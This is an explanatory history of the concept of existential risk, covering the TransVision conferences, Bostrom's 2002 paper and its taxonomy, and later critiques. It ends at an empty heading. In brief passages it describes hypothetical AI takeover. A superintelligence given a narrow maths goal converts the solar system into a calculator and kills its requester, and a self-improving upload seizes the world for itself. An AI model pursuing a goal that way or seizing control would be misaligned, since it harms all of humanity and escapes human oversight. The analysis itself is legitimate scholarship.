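# Existential risk at TransVision and in Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper

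## What was TransVision, and how did the idea of existential risk reach it?

TransVision was a series of conferences for transhumanists, who believe that humans may and should use technology to extend their lifespan and their mental and physical capacities far beyond present limits. The series developed around the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in early 1998. The first four conferences took place in Europe. For the fourth, in Berlin in June 2001, the organisers announced a talk by Bostrom on the extinction of humanity. *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's March 2002 paper behind the talk, defined an existential risk as, in brief, a threat to the survival or the long-term potential of intelligent life from Earth.

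### The association and its meetings

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, before the movement existed, and Max More, a British émigré to California, later gave it its modern sense, as Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first met transhumanist ideas in the 1990s on its email forum, the Extropians list. The Institute leaned libertarian. Bostrom and Pearce wanted an umbrella group that would include transhumanists of all political views and that academics would take seriously. Bostrom writes of freeing the movement from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings.

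They were open about this ambition. In *Announcement*, a message of 2 February, Bostrom (1998) said the WTA aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom (1998) reported in *WTA Update 2* that by October the association had 275 members, up from 120 at the end of May, and that its journal had published its second paper.

Bostrom also changed his usual definition of the movement. He had been saying that "we can and should" use technology to overcome biological limits. In April, Bostrom (1998) proposed in *Transhumanist Declaration* to say instead that technology will dramatically transform the human condition, and that it is good to overcome those limits by rational methods. The new wording includes a forecast as well as a hope, and anyone who accepts the forecast has reason to ask how the transformation could go badly.

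The early TransVisions were small and sociable, and the surviving reports contain little about existential risk. Staring (1998), in *TransVision '98*, invited transhumanists to the Dutch town of Weesp for 5 to 7 June 1998 and had beds for 27. Bostrom introduced the WTA there by asking everyone to close their eyes, recall the greatest moment of their lives and imagine an endless future much better than that. Kamphuis (1998), in *Transvision '98*, found the exercise rather "cultish" but the image compelling. The rest of his report covers how to live as a transhuman, how to handle the press, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He mentions no talk about catastrophe. A year later the Swedish group Aleph held the second meeting in a former prison in Stockholm. According to Sandberg (1999), in *Transhumanists go to jail!*, Bostrom spoke on bioethics,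 and other speakers covered intelligence amplification, the internet in Africa and genetic modification against common diseases.

In *FW: TVMM*, an email with the provisional programme for the July 2000 meeting in London, Bostrom (2000) scheduled himself to speak for fifty minutes after lunch on "The ethics of machine intelligence". The title doesn't show whether he meant to discuss what people owe to intelligent machines, what such machines might do to people, or both. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, was to give the last talk, "My Life as a Cyborg". Bostrom later cited a book by Warwick as a defence of the idea that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate humanity in a conventional war, but he considered that outcome extremely unlikely. He worried instead about machines far more capable than people.

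### The technologies transhumanists expected

Bostrom wrote for readers who already shared a vocabulary. A *posthuman* is a being with capacities far greater than those of present humans, and Bostrom used "posthumanity" for a society of such beings. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that outclasses the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, counted scientific creativity, practical wisdom and social skills among those fields. An *upload* is a mind that has moved from a brain to a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a working model of it on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive the procedure.

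*Molecular nanotechnology* is the proposed building of objects atom by atom. Its central device is the assembler, a machine that could position single atoms to make almost any structure that chemistry permits, including a copy of itself. Living cells do a limited version of this when they copy themselves and build proteins. Nobody had made an artificial assembler when Bostrom wrote, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological ones are impossible. Bostrom replied in his 2005 history that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in the case for them. Assemblers raise the fear of extinction because a machine that could make copies of itself out of soil and plants might, if it escaped control, continue until it had used up the living world.

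### Fears of extinction before 2001

The engineer Eric Drexler discussed such dangers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing. Bostrom's paper draws on the book for two points. The first is the "active shield", a worldwide defence against hostile replicators, which Bostrom expected to be harder to develop than the replicators themselves. The second is that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because a builder of nanomachines, unlike a maker of nuclear weapons, needs no rare isotopes and no large, conspicuous factory. Also in 1986, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Bostrom tried out his paper on a Foresight audience before he took it to Berlin.

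The philosopher John Leslie had written a book about the subject, *The End of the World* (1996), which covered both how humanity might die out and the ethics of extinction. Bostrom called the book excellent and referred readers to its first two chapters for fuller accounts of several disasters on his own list.

Transhumanists put the warning into their founding texts within months of starting the WTA. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a draft from late March 1998, describes two possible tragedies and gives them equal weight. One is that technophobia and needless prohibitions might deprive people of enormous benefits. The other is that a war or disaster, fought or caused with advanced technology, might wipe out intelligent life. The drafters thought that openness to new technology offered a better chance of turning it to advantage than trying to ban it. On 8 April Bostrom announced the Transhumanist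 Declaration, apparently a revision of this draft under a new name. The March 2009 revision shifts the balance. It uses Bostrom's term, existential risks, and calls reducing them an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding.

Bostrom's own introduction to transhumanism, also from 1998, lists "Extinction of intelligent life" among prospects that include lifelong emotional well-being and the colonisation of space. He feared that terrorists might obtain nanotechnology before anyone had built adequate defences, and that the technology might give attack a decisive advantage over defence. He also thought it fairly likely that there were further risks nobody had yet imagined. He revised the essay slightly in 2001, so some of this wording may date from the year of the Berlin meeting.

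The argument reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy called on people to give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of the dangers ahead. His critics answered that a ban was unrealistic, would forfeit great benefits, and might increase the danger by driving research underground or into less hesitant countries. In the same month, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published a study of "global ecophagy", in which runaway self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. He examined some limits on the process and recommended policies.

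So by 2001 transhumanists already knew this fear and had argued over what to do about it. But they had no common name for dangers as different as an uncontrolled nanomachine and a nuclear war, and no way to compare them.

### An argument on the Extropians list

The term "existential risk" was in use before Bostrom's paper was public. On 30 April 2001, Eugen Leitl and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing on the Extropians list about whether to hold back artificial intelligence. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists Leitl as one of its 22 original authors. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, working on what he called Friendly AI, or AI designed to be safe for humanity.

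Leitl, whose words survive in Yudkowsky's reply, thought machines would be dangerous if they were big, fast and powerful, grew exponentially and had agendas of their own, whatever those agendas were. He expected evolutionary pressure to make them that way, and he compared building them to letting children play Russian roulette. He thought a non-negligible probability of disaster was enough reason to oppose the attempt. Leitl agreed with Joy, but he asked for something milder than Joy's relinquishment: "just hold the horses until we're ready."

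In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that nobody can eliminate planetary risks, "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks", and asked Bostrom whether the paper was out yet. Yudkowsky argued that since some risk will remain whatever people do, the task is to minimize the total, which makes the order in which technologies arrive important. He wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology because succeeding at Friendly AI would do more to help people survive nanotechnology than the reverse.

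He backed the argument with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that one policy carries a certain 20% risk of existential disaster. A second policy offers a 1% chance of escaping all risk and a 99% chance of facing a 60% risk. The overall risk under the second policy is

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

almost three times as high. Yet people who cannot tolerate existential risk at all will choose the second policy, Yudkowsky thought, because they see a 20% risk and a 60% risk as the same total disaster. Once those two look alike, the 1% chance of complete safety is the only difference left to notice. He believed that this was the emotional force behind Joy's proposal.

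The arithmetic is correct, but changing either of two assumptions enough would change the answer. Yudkowsky assumed that an effort to stop the technology almost always fails, and that a failed effort triples the danger because "rogue factions" would then build AI or nanotechnology in secret. If failure still means a 60% risk, the second policy becomes safer once its chance of success passes two in three. If the chance of success stays at 1%, the second policy is worse only when failure pushes the risk above about 20.2%, so it would not be worse if a failed ban left the risk unchanged.

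The example also leaves out the time to prepare that Leitl had asked for. A delay might lower the risk of the eventual attempt without removing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attempts at delay succeed and lower the risk to 10%, while the other half fail and raise it to 30%. The average is 20%, the same as the risk of going ahead at once. Whether to slow down therefore depends on secrecy, enforcement and what people would do with the extra years, and neither man had enough evidence about these to settle the matter. Yudkowsky held that he had explained in detail why slowing down increases risk, and that Leitl should explain in equal detail why it would decrease it.

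### From Palo Alto to Berlin and into print

Bostrom had presented an early version of the paper that same month, at a special-interest session of the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto, California, and an expanded text followed. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice to Foresight's readers, Bostrom asked for comments, wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute, and noted his attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. In *Existential Risks*, sent to the Extropians list on 12 May, Bostrom (2001) linked to what he called a presentable version and added a "spoiler-warning" for those going to Berlin, where he would give the paper again.

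In January, Prengel (2001), in *Transvision 2001*, called for contributions to the Berlin conference on behalf of the German Transhumanist Association. He suggested topics including uploading, nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, and left the list open, but did not mention risk. Prengel (2001), in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, listed nine confirmed talks on 22 April. The most common theme was bodies and lifespans, with two talks on ageing, one on a German cryonics facility and one on the freedom to modify one's own body. In the abstract for one of the talks on ageing, João Pedro de Magalhães called ageing the greatest obstacle to transhumanists. Three weeks after listing the talks, Prengel (2001), in *Peter Houghton @ TransVision 2001*, added a tenth speaker, the first person to receive a battery-powered Jarvik 2000 heart pump.

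Only one of the nine talks, Bostrom's, was about extinction. Prengel called it "On Extinction Probability of Humanity" in the list of speakers and "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong" above the abstract. The second title fits the abstract better, since Bostrom promised a classification of existential risks and some policy implications there but did not mention estimating a probability.

The abstract went through at least three versions, which partly show how the paper developed. In the version for Berlin, Bostrom wrote of threats that could harm the course of civilisation "for all time to come". By 12 May he had contrasted these with hazards that people can endure, and claimed that ordinary ways of managing risk do not work for existential ones. In the published version he also mentioned nuclear holocaust near the beginning, as a well-known threat alongside the newer ones. All three versions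 use nanotechnology and machine intelligence as their leading examples and omit biotechnology, which the body of the paper discusses separately.

No known report describes the discussion in Berlin. The programme and Bostrom's message of 12 May show what he intended to present, but not how the audience responded to the idea that everyone might die.

The paper came out in March 2002 in volume 9 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the WTA's scholarly journal, which was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom had helped to found the WTA. In 2001 he met with the journal's editor, Mark Walker, and the sociologist James Hughes, and their meeting led the WTA to reorganise as a formal body with a constitution. Oxford University's catalogue entry for Bostrom (2002), *Existential risks*, nevertheless lists the article as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanks several anonymous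 referees. The same entry gives the publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that did not exist until 2004, so that detail must reflect a later arrangement.

Bostrom wrote at least part of the text before the attacks of 11 September 2001, including a passage recommending more money for civil defence and epidemic monitoring. He says so in a note to that passage, and adds that American priorities had since moved in the direction he advocated.

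In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Leslie and Freitas for comments and Joy for discussions, so three of the people who had written about extinction before him had some part in his paper. He also thanks the audience at the Foresight gathering in Palo Alto, but does not mention the Berlin audience. That omission is weak evidence about what happened in Berlin, because someone who heard the talk there in June could be among the individuals he thanks by name, and because he was already circulating a full draft six weeks before the conference opened.

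## What did Bostrom mean by an existential risk?

Bostrom began the 2002 paper with a general way to compare risks, from the theft of a car to the end of humanity. He measured each risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is.

### The grid of six kinds of risk

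Bostrom divided scope into personal, local and global, where a global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. He divided intensity into endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster either kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of living the life they hope for. A life sentence in prison is terminal in this sense, and so is the permanent enslavement of a people. The grid has one example in each cell:

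| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk, such as extinction |

Bostrom defined an existential risk, the last cell, as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition applies the wide sense of "terminal" to humanity as well as to individuals. A prisoner serving life survives but loses the future he wanted, and a species could also survive but lose its future.

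Bostrom used "endurable" even for severe disasters, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. By the same test, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, although it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

Bostrom treats probability as subjective, so a risk can be real even if the disaster was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because the people deciding at the time could not be certain of that. On this account, a risk can disappear just because people learn more.

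The grid also seems to class ageing as an existential risk, because ageing is global and terminal, even though it does not threaten humanity's survival. The philosopher Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, reports that this case prompted Bostrom to add a "transgenerational" level of scope in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book he edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Torres thought the new level mixed up space and time. A heritable mutation, for example, might affect one person today and many descendants later, which would make it both personal and transgenerational. Torres would record spatial and temporal scope separately.

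Bostrom and Ćirković also gave a rough threshold for a *global catastrophic risk*. They would count a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, but not one that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, and they left the range in between vague. This threshold depends on the amount of damage, whereas a disaster is existential only if the damage is permanent. A permanent halt to progress might be existential even if it killed nobody. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would pass the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential because humanity would recover.

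### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on relativity.

- In a **bang**, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or because someone meant to destroy it. A terrorist might release self-copying machines that consume the biosphere.
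- In a **crunch**, human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. A world government might use surveillance or mind control to make itself secure against revolt, and then stop technological progress.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. The first upload to improve its own intelligence might outstrip everyone else, prevent others from uploading, and arrange the world to suit itself.
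- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolution among posthumans. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition would change their population far faster than it changes ours. Some might spend part of their resources on play or other "hobbies" that bring no advantage, while others spent everything on growth. Unless someone enforced property rights almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would eventually die out, and the winners might not be conscious. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax those who spent everything on growth. He offered this eleven-step argument as a suggestive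 narrative, not a proof.

He considered crunches much less probable than bangs, and gave shrieks a "substantial probability".

### How the bangs rank, and how they would happen

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered pathogen, and an accident with nanotechnology, or "gray goo". Then came unforeseen dangers, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no separate probabilities, so readers can't tell how much more likely he thought one risk was than another.

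Bostrom ranked nuclear war second because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't kill everyone, given how little was known about its effects on the climate and how large future arsenals might become. The simulation entry rests on an argument that future civilisations may run so many detailed simulations of their past that most minds like ours would be simulated. If we are simulated, whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom thought it would be dishonest to omit this risk while nobody had refuted the argument.

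In the nanotechnology scenario, self-copying robots the size of bacteria could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. Because a defence against them, an "active shield", would be harder to develop than the robots, Bostrom foresaw a period in which one malicious person with the technology could end intelligent life.

Governments might cause the same result without any terrorist. Drawing on work by Mark Gubrud, Bostrom described two kinds of instability: *arms race instability*, in which each rival does best to keep adding weapons whatever the other does, and *crisis instability*, in which each does best to strike first. Two roughly equal powers with nanotechnology would then arm as fast as they could until some crisis started a war.

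He ranked accidents lower because engineers could prevent them in several ways. They could build robots that do not copy themselves, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that nearly any mutation stopped them working. But he doubted that armies would keep to such rules, and compared the danger to the risk of accidental war between states with nuclear missiles on alert.

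Bostrom described the AI scenario in one short paragraph. The makers of a superintelligence might give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, for instance by turning a subgoal (a means to some further end) into a supergoal (an end in itself). In his example, people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem. They want the answer because it would be useful to them, but the machine treats finding it as its only goal. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Great power and an instruction that leaves out most of what the machine's makers care about are enough to cause this, even without hostility. Bostrom assumed that superior intellect would bring such power, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis.

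Bostrom's example from biotechnology was an experiment by Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests. They accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice, according to Bostrom. The virus does not affect humans, but he reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published their work openly, and he could not see how an open field would keep dangerous results secret. The experiment is good evidence that scientists can accidentally make a virus more lethal and that vaccines may then fail, but it is much weaker evidence that a virus could cause human extinction. The "doomsday virus" that Bostrom feared would also need a long latent period, so that it could spread before anyone noticed.

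### Where superintelligence fits

Bostrom listed superintelligence both as a bang, if it annihilates humankind, and as a shriek, if it takes over and carries out faulty goals. In a note he considered a third possibility, a machine that simply holds humanity back for ever. He thought this would be a shriek if the machine itself counted as a form of posthumanity. Otherwise it would presumably be a crunch. (The note has "whimper", apparently by mistake, since he attached it to the section on crunches and a whimper requires a posthuman civilisation.)

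The class of a disaster therefore depends on what survives and whether the survivor counts as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The solar-system calculator kills everyone, but it is intelligent and comes from Earth. If a machine can count as such life, that life has not died out, and the disaster is not a bang by Bostrom's wording. It is still existential, because a solar system devoted to one calculation realises almost none of its potential.

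Torres constructed a harder case, in which someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist and its copies make themselves superintelligent. They kill all humans, then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life has neither ended nor lost its potential, at least as transhumanists understand potential, so under the 2002 definition the killing of every human being is not an existential disaster. Torres suggested specifying the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. The case would then count as an existential disaster, as most people would want, but the concept would depend openly on whom people care about.

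The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts part of what Torres wanted to avoid. Greaves holds that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Anyone with a special concern for humans will disagree, and Bostrom's definition does not settle the disagreement.

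### Never becoming posthuman as a disaster

Bostrom's one-sentence definition of an existential risk does not mention posthumans, but his definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers all do. A peaceful and healthy society that never advanced beyond present human capacities would have suffered a crunch, under the heading of "technological arrest". Bostrom accepted this, writing that, given how he had defined the term, failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and that without technology the chances of avoiding one would be nil. The last claim is true by definition, so it is not evidence that technology makes anyone safer.

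Bostrom raised the idea, without endorsing it, that even a delay in reaching a posthuman world might count as an existential risk. If a desirable posthuman world has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would die first unless medicine or cryonics saved them.

The connection is plainer in *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), where Bostrom made the chance to explore posthuman ways of living the core value of transhumanism. He named three conditions for realising it: global security, technological progress and wide access to the technology. Under global security, which he treated as a means to the posthuman future, he repeated the 2002 definition. He called this condition the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project" because people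 who are extinct, or who have permanently lost the ability to develop, cannot explore anything.

The conditions can conflict. Bostrom noted that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hoped for, and took this as a reason to move as quickly as possible, other things being equal. But he wanted people to avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost", so avoiding one should take priority when moving quickly adds to the danger.

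Bostrom also had an answer for readers who don't want to be posthuman. Following the philosopher David Lewis, he suggested that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Posthuman values might therefore already be ours, even though we can't yet appreciate them. This is a reason to learn more about posthuman life, but it doesn't show that people who understood that life would choose it. In defining the crunch class, Bostrom treated the permanent loss of that life as a disaster before anyone knows whether they would.

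### Objections from two directions

Critics object that Bostrom built a contested ideal into what looks like a concept of safety. Torres pointed out that "potential" has no agreed meaning. A transhumanist may measure it by growth in technology and intelligence, while an anarcho-primitivist may think humanity will reach it by returning to hunting and gathering, and no fact settles which of them is right. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the 2002 paper to two moral views, transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism in which adding happy people makes the world better.

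Some versions of the criticism are overstated. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres and Sirius discuss an initial definition of existential risk, which Torres paraphrases as anything that might prevent the creation of a posthuman civilisation. This paraphrase fits Bostrom's categories of bangs and crunches, but not shrieks and whimpers, in which some form of posthumanity does arise.

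In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) imagine humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. On Bostrom's approach, this counts as an existential catastrophe, as does extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree, and cite a 2007 survey of WTA members in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. They recognise that the survey describes transhumanists and doesn't measure how many other people share their views. They also grant that an unrepresentative view may be correct. But they worry about a small group deciding which risks everyone should run, so they want to separate the study of catastrophes from the question of which futures are good.

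In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of beliefs, beginning with transhumanism, that they consider influential in Silicon Valley. The organisation Globaia reports that they also object that the 2002 paper includes "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones.

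Bostrom did list the entry among the crunches, but he added that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that natural selection was much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the issue moot. The entry supports the complaint about what he chose to value, but he did not present it as a pressing danger. The wider charge about ancestry is harder to apply to the concept, since a person can reject both eugenics and transhumanism and still want to prevent an engineered pandemic. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

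The opposite complaint came from within transhumanism. In September 2015 the IEET, the think tank named as publisher in Oxford's entry for the 2002 paper, published an article, apparently by the sociologist Steve Fuller, that called Bostrom's idea "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller objected that Bostrom treats risk as a threat to prevent, when a transhumanist should ask what a radical change makes possible. His model was Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller also asked where the cyborgs were in Bostrom's story, and accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*.

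The accusation about bodies does not fit the 2002 paper, in which uploads are central. Kahn's example also belongs in a different cell of the grid, because someone has to survive a disaster and recover to profit from it. Fuller's stronger point is that people often come to want the world they expect to get, so a later generation may be glad of changes that an earlier one would have called ruinous. That makes it hard to say who should judge whether a posthuman world is a shriek.

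### The 2013 definition

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept both halves of the old definition but qualified them. The extinction must now be "premature", and the lost potential must be for "desirable future development". The grid now extends to "pan-generational" scope, which covers all or almost all future generations, so ageing is clearly a different kind of problem from existential risk. "Crushing" replaces "terminal" as the highest severity.

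In place of posthumanity he put *technological maturity*, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. The new classes are:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches it, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
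- **Flawed realisation**, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Machines without consciousness might replace biological minds and leave a rich world with nobody to enjoy it.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens.

The first three roughly match bangs, crunches and shrieks, but the old whimpers are now split between categories. Wasteful evolutionary competition counts as flawed realisation if the way humanity reached maturity made it unavoidable, while conquest by aliens counts as subsequent ruination.

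Bostrom's best reply to the charge of partisanship, made in the same paper, is that people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve their ability to recognise it and steer towards it later. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability. This argument does not require anyone to want to be posthuman. Bostrom added that other moral outlooks give reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Greaves strengthens the reply with examples that do not depend on valuing enhancement, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

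The reply works well for extinction and tyranny. It is less convincing for Cremer and Kemp's sustainable billion years, because keeping every option open may mean developing technologies that could cause a bang. A society might reasonably give up some options to avoid that danger, and Bostrom's uncertainty about values does not show that doing so would be wrong.

The new wording loosens the tie to transhumanism. It requires a technologically mature civilisation to be able to enhance human biology, but not to do so. Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, all things considered. But he describes stagnation and the other survivable classes as comparable in seriousness to extinction, and he holds that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

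## How likely did Bostrom think disaster was, and what should be done?

Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He said the chance could be estimated directly, by examining each danger separately, or indirectly, by reasoning from general features of the world. His recommendations ranged from more research to, in one extreme case, war.

### Adding up the dangers

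On the direct route, a forecaster gives each specific disaster a probability, adds the probabilities together and subtracts the total from one to get the chance of reaching a posthuman world. The forecaster would first have to answer hard questions. How much harder is it to build a reliable defence against nanobots than to build a nanobot that can survive in the wild? How long could governments keep assemblers away from malicious people? Will superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology come first?

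Adding the chances of separate disasters gives the total risk only if no more than one of them can happen. Six independent disasters with a 20% chance each add up to an impossible 120%, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A forecaster can make addition valid by estimating how likely each disaster is to happen first, since only one can. But these estimates depend on one another. If people prevent one disaster, the others have more time to happen, so the total risk falls by less than the estimate for the one prevented.

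### Arguments from general features of the world

The indirect arguments require fewer guesses about future machines. One starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrial life. If many Earth-like planets produced civilisations that spread visibly through space, astronomers should have noticed. At least one step between an Earth-like planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, and the economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, for instance at the origin of self-copying molecules or of complex cells. Otherwise it lies ahead of us, and perhaps almost every civilisation destroys itself at a certain level of technology.

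Because biology is consistent with a filter in the past, Bostrom concluded that we could not yet infer much about our prospects from the argument. That would change if explorers found life that had evolved independently on another planet. He thought this discovery would be bad news, and worse if the life were multicellular, because more of the early steps would then look easy.

A second group of arguments concerns *observation selection effects*, distortions that arise because only survivors can look back at their history. If natural disasters sterilised nearly every Earth-like planet, all observers would still find themselves on one of the exceptions, with a long record of survival behind them. Our record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, but this does not show how likely disaster is.

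The *Doomsday argument* treats each of us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. If vast numbers of people were still to come, we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early, so the argument favours a shorter future. Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in our case.

He also used the simulation argument to claim that anyone who believes we are not in a simulation must accept one of two conclusions. Either we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. Only the first implies a disaster, since posthumans might have harmless reasons for not running simulations. The argument therefore rules out some hopeful futures without showing that we are doomed.

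Finally, Bostrom suspected a *good-story bias*. People learn about the future largely from fiction, and sudden extinction with no heroes and no successors would make a poor story, so they may underrate dull disasters and overrate dramatic ones. This suggests which way to correct an estimate, but not by how much, and Bostrom called the evidence on how people judge risk ambiguous. For example, about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, but another study he cited was consistent with the public estimating risks rationally.

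### The 25% figure

Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that putting the probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. None of his indirect arguments leads to the 25% figure, and he gave no separate probabilities that a reader could combine to get it.

Bostrom also gave no time frame for the 25% figure. Just afterwards he discussed which risks are greatest over "a couple of centuries or less", but did not say that the 25% covered the same period. The period matters because a 25% risk within one century is alarming, while the same total spread evenly over ten centuries is about 2.8% per century.

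Two predictions of nuclear war in Bostrom's notes show that well-informed people can differ widely in such judgements and that very confident people can be wrong, although he did not cite them to make that point. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design American nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

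In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, and that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. He also explained why a very low calculated risk may be unreliable. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that their analysis is badly flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of ten in a million, ten times the risk they calculated.

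Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake, so the policy argument does not depend on the 25% figure.

### Why ordinary precautions fail

Bostrom argued that people cannot learn to manage existential risks from experience, as they usually do with other dangers when they improve building codes after earthquakes or aircraft after crashes. Nobody gets a second attempt after an existential disaster, so he thought people must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He allowed a partial exception for meteors, since small impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but most of the serious risks on his list have no such milder version.

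Safety from extinction is also a *global public good*. Everyone benefits from it, even those who don't pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others and the world spends too little on it. Future generations, who would benefit most, cannot pay for it.

Bostrom therefore called for more research and public debate, joking that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He wanted an international framework to share the costs fairly and, in the long run, a security system that could prevent arms races, so that nations would not each rely on their own strength. Some of his proposals were cheap, such as having governments spend more on tracking asteroids and a public watchdog commission reviews of risky physics experiments. Existing reviews often depended on the integrity of researchers who had a stake in the experiments going ahead.

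### Which technology should come first?

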